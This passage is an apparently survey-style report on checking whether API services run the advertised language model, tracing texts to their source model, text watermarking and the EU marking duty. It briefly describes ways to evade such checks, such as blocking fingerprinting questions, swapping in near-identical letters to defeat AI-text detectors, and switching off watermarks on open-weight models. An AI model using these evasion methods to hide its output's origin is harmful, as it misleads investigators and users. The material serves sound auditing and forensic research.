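Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer at 10. The difference between the two sets is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service runs the advertised model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to 0. To judge whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the user shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets differ by at least 6.

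Each check by Gao and colleagues used 250 short answers from the service, 10 to each of 25 prompts. With a false positive rate of 5%, the test's median power (the share of real changes it catches) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. When they replaced one model with another, the power was 100% except within the Llama family. It was 75% between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and 76% between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

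Cai and colleagues had less success detecting quantised copies. They trained Sun and colleagues' classifier to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, and it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Model Equality Testing detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false positive rate. Both studies used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, so their results probably differ because of the models tested or the number of answers.

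Quantisation may be hard to detect because it changes the model so little. In benchmark tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of general-knowledge questions correctly and its quantised copy answered 77.8%. Such a swap might matter to a researcher who needs to reproduce an experiment, though perhaps not to a user who only wants good answers.

### Asking more revealing questions

LLMmap needs far fewer answers because it asks questions that models are known to answer differently. Its eight questions include "Who created you?", a harmful request that most models refuse in their own characteristic words, and a sentence that mixes languages. It was about 90% accurate with three questions and just over 95% accurate with all eight. LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with a version fine-tuned by another company. Pasquini and colleagues trained and tested LLMmap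 with different system prompts and temperatures, so using it did not require knowing a service's exact settings.

LLMmap can also add a new model to its reference list without retraining. In this mode, it was about 81% accurate on models that were not in its training data. But a fixed list of questions is easy to block. When a simulated service hid answers that named a developer or refused a request, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, although a different set of questions restored most of it.

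Ordinary services can cause similar problems without trying to evade a test. A medical assistant, for example, may refuse questions unrelated to medicine. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore asks questions that fit the service's purpose. It gives the service's answers to each candidate model, asks the candidates to continue them or answer follow-up questions, and chooses the candidate whose responses are most similar to the service's. With 18 system prompts and 27 candidates, it named the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more often than the earlier method used for comparison.

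*One Token Is Enough* tests a service with questions that look like ordinary requests, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". A single answer reveals little, but the distribution of repeated answers differs between models. Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often and Llama 3.3 returned 53 most often. The test compares the service's distribution with that of a trusted reference using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

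A check with 240 one-word answers cost between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, and had an equal error rate of 9.5% when it compared two batches of answers collected through the same mix of providers. When the reference answers came from a different provider, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880, so an honest provider can look suspicious if the reference answers came from another one. The test excludes models that always reason before answering, because the reasoning might change the distribution of answers.

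Some services reveal the probabilities of the tokens they generate. A user with the advertised model's weights can calculate what those probabilities should be and compare. The comparison can reveal even small changes to the model, but differences in hardware and software also change the probabilities slightly. Cai and colleagues first described the method as the strongest software check available. The later NeurIPS version of their paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concludes that the method fails in commercial use because of this ordinary variation. Many services also don't provide the necessary data. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock revealed no token probabilities, and OpenAI revealed only those of the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

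### Honest services that look dishonest

A provider that serves the advertised model still has to choose a temperature, and may exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add a system prompt. These choices change the output, and providers often don't document them. A test that compares a service with one reference setup may therefore wrongly indicate that an honest provider is running a different model.

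In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these changes from substitution. Their main idea is that changing a setting affects all of a service's answers, while partial substitution affects only some. Averages can't distinguish the two. Suppose a score measures how unusual each answer is for the advertised model, and a substitute's answers score one standard deviation higher on average. If the substitute handles 10% of requests, the overall average rises by 0.1 standard deviations. A slightly higher temperature that raises every answer's score by 0.1 standard deviations would raise the average by the same amount.

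API-TAIL therefore looks for individual answers that remain unusual after adjusting for the settings. It runs the advertised model on the user's computer to compute each answer's Fast-DetectGPT score, with the sign reversed. The score is in standard deviations and is high if the answer contains words the advertised model would rarely use there. API-TAIL then finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores average about 0, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3.

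If scores from the advertised model followed a bell curve exactly, only about 0.3 answers in 200 would score above 3. Real settings produce more, so Mei and colleagues generated answers from that model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings for each test. For each combination, they found the count of answers above 3 that batches exceed no more than 5% of the time. The threshold was the highest of these counts, 5 to 8 answers in 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

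They checked the thresholds on 26 endpoints (each a particular model served by a particular provider) that they judged honest from documentation and a short test. Seventeen served Qwen3.8 27B and nine served Gemma 4 31B. API-TAIL wrongly flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The error rate depended heavily on the range of settings used in calibration. When that range left out repetition penalties, API-TAIL wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. It also flagged another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

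### Twenty answers in two hundred

If a provider swaps the model on 10% of requests, a user who sends 200 requests gets about 20 answers from the substitute, usually between 12 and 28. The user doesn't know which answers those are. On short answers from Qwen, API-TAIL raised an alarm only if at least 8 answers stood out. About 40% of the substitute's answers therefore had to stand out individually, unless some genuine answers did too.

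The table shows the power of API-TAIL with 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400. Mei and colleagues simulated the swaps by mixing answers they generated from the advertised model with real answers from services running the substitutes.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% swapped, short | 5% swapped, long | 10% swapped, short | 10% swapped, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
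| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 27B, outside provider | 9% | 19% | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 27B, developer's service | 11% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 23% | 74% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.8 Flash | 29% | 69% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 29% | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
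| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B | 54% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Substitutes from other model families were the easiest to detect, and the previous release of the advertised model was the hardest. Longer answers usually helped because the substitute had more chances to produce an unlikely word. Doubling the number of requests to 400 also helped. For the outside provider's Qwen3.6 27B, it raised the power to detect a 10% swap from 33% to 62% on short answers and from 69% to 93% on long ones.

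The exception was Qwen3.6 27B from the developer's own service. It was almost never detected from its long answers, even when it handled 25% of 400 requests. This older model was much easier to detect when another provider served it, so the developer's default settings probably made its answers look more typical of the new model.

When its thresholds allowed for the same range of honest settings, Model Equality Testing caught none of the 10% swaps that Mei and colleagues tried. Its earlier success is consistent with this result, because Gao and colleagues tested full swaps with known settings. The result shows how much power a test can lose when it has to tolerate ordinary differences between providers. In a similar experiment, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports better results for full swaps, with an audit that flagged 78% of them but only 8% of small, honest temperature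 changes.

An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the method requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check a service that claims to run GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### What have audits of real services found?

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies advertised as running one of four Llama models. Eleven differed significantly from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers were unusually similar to one another, so the cause could be a lower temperature rather than a different model. The test allowed for two levels of numerical precision but not for other differences in settings. Mei and colleagues found that some of the endpoints they studied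 ignored the temperature a user requested.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services with stronger incentives to cheat. They resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, and don't document where their answers come from. The researchers searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used language models through an API used a shadow API. They then searched for those shadow APIs' web addresses elsewhere and eventually identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them.

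The researchers tested three of the 17 services in detail, choosing popular, publicly accessible ones that offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They ran LLMmap on eight models from each service between September and December 2025. The table shows which model each endpoint most resembled.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5 7B |
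| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | Same |
| GPT-5 mini | Same | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3 (0324) | Same | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | Same | DeepSeek Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) did not match the advertised model. Another three matched it but were much further from the reference than the official service was. Testing errors probably do not explain so many mismatches. In a trial with six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases in the trial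 and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

The failures are better evidence that something was wrong than of which model was running. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family. A provider has little reason to serve GPT-5 to someone who pays for GPT-5 mini, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models. The two cases where an endpoint advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4 9B are also doubtful. Those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5 7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4 9B, solved 3.3% of the problems in the same study. The true model may have been missing from LLMmap's list, in which case the closest match is weak evidence of what was running.

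The largest drop in performance occurred on endpoints that passed the identity check, so a user who checked only identity would have missed it. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly, while all three shadow versions scored about 37%, up to 47.21 percentage points lower. On legal questions, they scored 40 to 43 points lower. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but limited or switched off its reasoning to save money.

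Price was not a useful warning sign either, because the researchers found no relationship across the 24 endpoints between what a service charged and how much accuracy fell. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for a "GPT-4o mini" whose answers looked like those of Qwen2.5 7B. The results cover only three of the 17 services, and the researchers do not extend them to the others.

*One Token Is Enough* used one-word answers to test models offered through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. Answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a divergence of 0.141 from those of the open-weight Qwen3 235B. Two batches of answers from the same model typically differed by 0.140, and batches from different models by 0.463. The test therefore could not distinguish Palmyra X5 from Qwen3 235B.

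The study also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In 10 of these pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than those of some pairs of different models. The largest divergence was 0.716, between Cloudflare and Parasail for Llama 3.2 3B. Such differences are reasons to investigate rather than evidence of fraud, because updated weights, quantisation or stored answers could also explain them.

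### Do more capable models make swaps harder to detect?

A swap is hardest to detect when the substitute is a close relative of the advertised model. Model Equality Testing missed about a quarter of swaps within the Llama family but none between families, and API-TAIL performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of Qwen. The earlier results also showed that different sizes of one family can be hard to tell apart. As developers release new versions more often, providers will have more close relatives to choose from.

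The hardest swaps to detect are not always the most profitable. Qwen3.6 27B has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8 27B, so it probably costs about as much to run. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B is cheaper because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. When this model handled 10% of requests, API-TAIL detected the swap 73% of the time on short answers and almost always on long ones. Resellers of closed models have different incentives because the developer sets the prices and may charge much less for an equally large older release.

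A wide gap in ability can make a swap easier to detect, provided the user asks hard enough questions. Suppose the advertised model solves 80% of a set of problems and the substitute solves 40%. A user who tries 20 problems and flags a swap at 12 or fewer correct answers will catch a full swap 98% of the time and wrongly flag the advertised model about 3% of the time. If the substitute solves 75%, the same test catches a full swap only 10% of the time. A partial swap is also harder to detect. If a substitute that solves 40% handles 10% of requests, the expected score falls only from 80% to 76%.

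*KBF* (2026) instead uses differences in what models know, testing them with questions close to the limit of their knowledge. Across 16 endpoints from eight families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would make economic sense for a provider. It also raised no false alarms in 16 checks of endpoints that ran the right model, but that is too few checks to show that false alarms are rare. A test with a 17% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 16 checks.

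Differences in ability may not show on easier questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9% and GPT-4o mini, the model it may have replaced on service H, scored 44.6%. On the harder AIME problems, they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. As models improve, users will need harder questions to tell a leading model from a cheap one, and for many everyday requests the two may give equally good answers. Users also can't tell from a low score what caused it, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show.

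No study described so far has run the same audit on successive generations of models while keeping everything else fixed, so there is no direct evidence that swaps are becoming harder to detect. For the most capable models, limited access may be a bigger obstacle than similar style. Developers rarely publish these models' weights, which API-TAIL requires, and some leading models always reason before answering, so the one-word test can't be used on them. Users can still compare a service that advertises one of these models with the developer's official service, and tests of how a model uses tools may help with agents.

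All these tests also become weaker if a provider actively tries to pass them, since fingerprints can be imitated.

### Can hardware settle the question?

Hardware attestation gives the user a signed record of what a computer is running, rather than statistical evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot secretly alter. When the service starts, the hardware calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software and model weights in the protected area and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one for the advertised model. Changing even one parameter would change the hash, so attestation can detect quantised copies that are almost impossible to recognise from their answers.

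Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with and without this protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
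| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, which charges by the token and handles many requests at once. A 2.9% loss of output is modest given how much stronger the evidence is. But the test used a small model on one processor, and the loss could differ for leading models, which run on many. The alternative, a mathematical proof that a computation ran correctly, is still far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters.

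Attestation also requires the provider to have recent hardware. Outsiders must be able to inspect the serving software, or they can learn little from its hash. The developer has to publish a hash of the weights, which it could do without releasing the weights. The user still has to trust the hardware manufacturer. The signed record must also cover settings such as the system prompt and the limit on reasoning. Otherwise, a provider could run the right model with settings that make it perform worse, as the shadow services may have done with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

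The biggest obstacle to attestation is that providers have to volunteer it. A company that hosts open-weight models could offer it to attract customers who need reliable results. A reseller of GPT-5 could not offer it alone, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI or its partners control. OpenAI would have to sign each answer, and the reseller would have to pass the signature on. Services that swap models have a strong reason to refuse, so their customers will still have to rely on statistical tests.

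## Can one text be traced to its source reliably enough to act on?

Attribution can give an investigator a useful lead about which model wrote a text, but rarely enough evidence to act on alone. Someone with a forged news report or a disputed essay usually has only the text, unlike a user checking a service. Its author may have edited it or used a model that no classifier has been trained on. Marks that developers add to their models' text can provide much stronger evidence, but only for text from those developers' models.

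### Why a good test can be wrong half the time

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 texts, and model X wrote 100 of them. A test catches 98% of X's texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 98 texts correctly and 99 wrongly, so only about half of the flagged texts are X's.

The general rule is the one that Mosteller and Wallace used for the Federalist Papers:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

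Here the odds before the test are 1 to 99. The test multiplies them by 98, which gives 98 to 99. The same test can be convincing or nearly useless, depending on how likely X was to begin with.

| Share of texts written by X | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

For a flag to be 99% reliable when X wrote 1% of the texts, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a test's rate is that low, a researcher would have to run it on about 30,000 texts by other authors without a single false positive.

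A second text from the same source helps if the test's mistakes are independent. Each flag would then multiply the odds by 98, so two would raise the probability of X from 1% to 99%. But mistakes often aren't independent. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the best judges attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Given fifty posts by Kimi K3, they would probably give the same wrong answer for almost all of them.

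### Edited, mixed and translated text

Modarres and colleagues measured how much of the signal remains when someone alters a text. They trained classifiers to choose among eight model families, each represented by one model, and had a language model paraphrase the answers. They also removed formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and some words at the beginning and end of texts.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
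|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Stripped | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased and stripped | 55.9% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

An accuracy of 55.9% is far above chance but weak as evidence. If the mistakes fall evenly on the seven wrong families, being named multiplies a family's odds of being the source by about 9. A family that started with a 1% probability of being the source would still have only an 8% probability. With the original text, the odds rise about 31-fold and the probability reaches 24%.

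Short texts are harder to trace. With only 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer, accuracy was about 22% for words from the beginning or middle and 27% for words from the end. A classifier trained on other prompts was right only 39% of the time on requests to combine several sources into one text, and about as often on rewriting tasks. Identifying the exact model within a family is even harder.

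When people and models write a text together, the best available methods mostly fail to trace it to its source. Ko and colleagues tested ten methods on the part of OpenTuringBench that mixes human and machine writing. Their own method, ATLAS, scored highest at 41.9%, compared with 99.8% on ordinary articles from the same benchmark. The other nine scored between 15% and 32%, and guessing among the eight sources would score 12.5%. An investigator also needs to know who wrote which part, which a single label can't show. Ko and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

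Accuracy also depends on which languages a classifier was trained on. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on news articles in 18 languages, written by human journalists and seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. The best classifiers had an F1 score of 0.93 when trained on all 18 languages. When classifiers were trained on one language and tested on all 18, the best score was 0.43 after training on English, 0.56 on Spanish and 0.68 on Russian.

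Part of the drop comes from having less training text, about 8,000 articles instead of 143,000. But a mixture of English, Spanish and Russian articles of the same total size raised the score to 0.72, so the variety of languages matters too. Languages distant from the training language remained difficult. On Chinese articles, the best classifier trained only on Spanish scored 0.32, while the best one trained on all the languages scored 0.87.

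These are old models, but Modarres and colleagues found similar losses with newer ones. A classifier trained on English answers was right 39.0% of the time on Chinese answers and 34.8% on Persian ones. One trained on Persian was right only 19.7% of the time on English. This weakness may mainly affect classifiers trained on few languages, since Claude Opus 5.5 recognised text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about as well in other languages as in English.

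### When the true source is not on the list

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of candidates picks one even when the true source isn't on the list, and its answer doesn't show the mistake.

For example, Ko and colleagues tested the three-family version of ATLAS on texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and four open-weight models from South Korea. It attributed more of each model's texts to GPT than to Claude or Gemini. Distillation may explain some of this, at least for Grok, but this version of ATLAS assigns every text to one of those three families, even when a model from another family wrote it.

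Wrong attributions can also fall mostly on one model. When La Cava and colleagues tested English-trained classifiers on other languages, two of the best ones attributed too many texts to Facebook's OPT. The Russian-trained versions attributed too many to a model called Eagle. The researchers suggest that classifiers default to these two models because their style varies least. The rate of false accusations against one developer can therefore be much higher than the average error rate.

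A "none of these" option helps only if it works on the models an investigator is likely to encounter. In their distillation test, Ko and colleagues used a "no good match" rule that rejected most texts from two small 2024 models. But it rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from each of seven recent, widely used models outside the three families.

Fine-tuned models make the list even less complete. Modarres and colleagues trained small sets of additional weights for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems, then varied how strongly these weights affected the model. The adapted model was easier to tell from the original when the effect was stronger. Distilled models can also develop distinctive patterns of their own, and the same researchers told three student models from their teachers with 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6% accuracy.

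These experiments used samples from both models in each pair. An investigator usually has no samples from a model that a company or criminal group has fine-tuned privately. Without them, a classifier can support only a comparison, such as "this text resembles Llama's output more than that of the other seven families we tested".

### What forensic linguists require

Courts have long heard evidence about who wrote a text. US federal judges assess expert evidence under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, lists the main factors: whether the method is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it.

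The error rate is probably the hardest of these for attribution to satisfy, because it varies from case to case. ATLAS was wrong 0.3% of the time on familiar model versions and 16% of the time on newer ones. An expert would have to measure errors on texts similar to the disputed one in genre, length, language and date. Mikros recommends validating methods on the same genre, continually updating benchmarks, and making claims "version-aware". An expert following this advice would state which versions they compared and concede that a later one might match better.

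Averages can also hide unfairness to particular groups. Mikros describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged English essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of these essays as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely misjudged texts by native speakers. The detectors probably misjudged the students' essays because they treated simple, predictable vocabulary as a sign of machine writing. Attribution can inherit this bias if an investigator first uses such a detector to decide whether a model wrote a text.

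People may also tamper with a text deliberately. In another experiment that Mikros cites, researchers replaced letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. The average score of seven detection systems fell from 0.64 to −0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An analyst can undo this substitution by restoring the ordinary letters before running the test, but has to think to check for it.

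An expert can avoid overstating the evidence by reporting only how strongly the test result supports attribution to X. In the example with 10,000 texts, a flag is 98 times as likely if X wrote the text as if another source did. The court can then combine this with other evidence, such as account records or drafts. For texts that a person and a model may have written together, Mikros recommends estimating the degree of AI involvement, and stating how uncertain the estimate is, instead of choosing between "human" and "AI". Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, which may have millions of users, not the person who used it.

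### How a deliberate mark works

A watermark avoids several of these problems because the developer decides in advance what pattern to look for. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several suitable next words and picks one at random. The watermark replaces the ordinary random numbers used for that choice with numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few words.

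A simplified version shows why readers can't see the mark but someone with the key can find it. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and", a model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The program draws two words at random with these probabilities, and the same word can be drawn twice. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. If the two drawn words differ, the program keeps the one with a 1, or picks one at random if their numbers match.

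Over many sentences, the program still chooses "overcast" 60% of the time, because both draws produce it 36% of the time and it wins half of the 48% of cases when the draws differ. But 62% of the chosen words now have a 1, instead of 50%. To check a text, the developer recalculates the numbers with the key and counts the 1s. If the model usually had a real choice of words, a long text has many more 1s than chance would produce.

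| How often the two draws differ | Tokens | 1s expected with the mark | 1s expected without it | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 120 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 800 | 480 | 400 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 200 | 105 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 800 | 420 | 400 | 1.4 |

With 800 tokens and draws that differ 40% of the time, the developer could set a false positive rate of one in a million and still catch about 80% of marked texts. Among the 9,900 texts that X did not write, the expected number of wrong flags would fall from 99 to about 0.01. SynthID-Text uses several rounds of such contests for each word, so its signal is stronger than the one in this example.

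The false positive rate is also easier to defend than a classifier's. Without the key, the numbers behave like coin tosses whoever wrote the text, so the rate doesn't depend on a list of rival models or on whether the author is a native speaker. The developer has to avoid counting repeated phrases as new evidence, because the same words in the same context always produce the same number.

Google DeepMind tested whether its watermark affects quality by using a watermarked model to answer some real Gemini requests. According to Anthropic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for the unmarked model. In a controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Neither result shows how often the watermark survives after people edit and share a text.

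### Does a mark weaken as models improve?

A model can write more like a person without weakening its watermark, because the check relies on the key, not on the model's style. A new version needs no new classifier as long as the developer keeps applying the watermark and keeps the key. The watermark is weaker in text that allows little choice of words. For instance, there is only one correct way to finish the title of Newton's *Principia*, and much of a computer program allows little variation. If newer models became more certain of each word, their watermarks would be harder to find, but greater capability doesn't necessarily have that effect.

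The mark also weakens when other people's words replace the model's. Anthropic says light editing usually leaves some of it, while a complete rewrite removes it. If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, the text may contain too few of Claude's words to detect the mark. A person's essay translated by Claude carries the mark because every word of the translation comes from Claude, even though the ideas are the person's.

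Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and that a missing one does not rule out AI. Mikros likewise advises treating watermarks as supporting evidence. Claude's mark contains no information about the user, so it cannot identify who asked for the text.

The greater limitation is that the developer has to add the mark and let outsiders check for it. Anthropic now marks text from most Claude models, including those offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the mark may be unreliable on six older models when a user changes settings such as the temperature. Its detector is in private preview for approved organisations, including regulators, police, journalists and researchers. Each developer has its own key, so checking a text for several developers' marks requires help from each of them.

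The program that picks a model's words adds this kind of watermark, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch it off. That gives a person planning a disinformation campaign a reason to choose such a model. Investigators still have to rely on fingerprints to trace unmarked text.

### The European duty to mark

European law now requires the developer's cooperation. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus and published on 24 July, gave providers of systems already on the EU market before 2 August another four months to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

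That transition ended on 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers older systems too. Providers that break it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). According to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, the rules do not require anyone to mark content generated before 2 August. Many older texts will therefore remain unmarked.

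A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list of signatories does not include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which must still obey the law if they provide such systems in the EU.

Very short texts remain a problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises remarks by Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code. She said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, and that the threshold agreed after discussions with major providers is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many social media posts and product reviews are shorter than that.

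The law requires marks for detecting AI-generated text, but the marks do not have to identify the model. If each developer's marks use a separate key, a match also reveals whose system processed the text.

### Leads and statistics, but not sole proof

Fingerprints help investigators decide where to look next. In the example with 10,000 texts, the test leaves 197 to examine, including 98 of the 100 that X wrote. An investigator can then look for stronger evidence, such as account records, drafts or payment details. Attribution can also suggest which developer to ask first for a watermark check. A wrong lead wastes some time but harms nobody as long as the investigator treats it as a lead.

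Statistics over many texts are more reliable than individual verdicts because known error rates can be corrected for:

share written by X = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The test flags 1.97% of the 10,000 texts. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by 0.97 gives 1%, the correct share, even though half of the individual flags are wrong. A platform could use this method to estimate how much of its content comes from one family of models, or a researcher could use it to track how that share changes over time.

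The correction works best when the share is large. If a researcher assumes a false positive rate of 1% when it is really 2%, a true share of 1% becomes an estimate of 2%, while a true share of 30% becomes an estimate of 30.7%. Estimates of small shares can therefore be badly wrong, especially when the texts differ from those used to measure the test's error rates.

The evidence does not support punishing a student, prosecuting a suspect or fining a company on a classifier's verdict alone. Modarres and colleagues say their own method should not be the sole basis for decisions about individuals. A verdict deserves more weight when other evidence has already reduced the candidates to two or three models, the text is long and unedited, and the analyst has tested the method on recent samples from each model. Even then, a company accused because of a resemblance could reply that another developer's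 model had learned to imitate its own.

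## Can deployed agents be identified by what they do?

An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, browse websites and call other programs. An observer can often identify the model from these actions, even when the agent writes almost no prose. But the observer usually needs earlier recordings of the same model in the same harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. The few relevant studies provide little evidence that stronger agents are harder to identify.

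A model's developer can check its logs to see which version handled a request. Outsiders have to infer it from whatever they can observe. A customer can set the agent tasks and watch it work. A website's operator sees clicks, scrolling and typing. An organisation under attack sees the requests that reach its servers and the commands that run there. Pasquini and colleagues describe a real campaign in which security researchers identified DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent from files the attacker had accidentally exposed, but defenders can't count on such mistakes.

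An employer may only want to know whether an unapproved agent is running on a company computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recommends combining evidence that a program connects to a model service with evidence of what it does on the machine. Ordinary chat programs also connect to model services, and a program's actions are not conclusive on their own.

### Which tool does the model choose?

When a model calls a tool, some commercial services drop any accompanying text and return only the tool's name and inputs. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a service by its choice of tools. The test gives the model 20 kinds of request, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that would each do the job, so that the choice depends on the model's preferences rather than its skill.

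They make each request 50 times and compare the share of answers that go to each tool with the shares from a trusted copy of the model:

distance = sum over all tools of (share in the reference − share in the service)²

Suppose the reference model picks three calendar tools 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, and the service picks them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The squared differences for this request add 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 to the distance. The test then shuffles the answers, as Model Equality Testing does, to check whether chance could explain the distance.

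AgentProv and two text-based tests, Model Equality Testing and a test based on how highly the reference model ranks each word, all distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. AgentProv's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms when a provider adds a system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues added each of three prompts, the shortest a single space, to five small models that were otherwise unchanged. AgentProv wrongly reported a substitution in one of the 15 cases (7%), compared with ten (67%) for Model Equality Testing and eight (53%) for the rank-based test. A new prompt seems to change a model's wording more easily than its choice of tool. With only 15 cases, though, AgentProv's actual false positive rate could be as high as about 30%.

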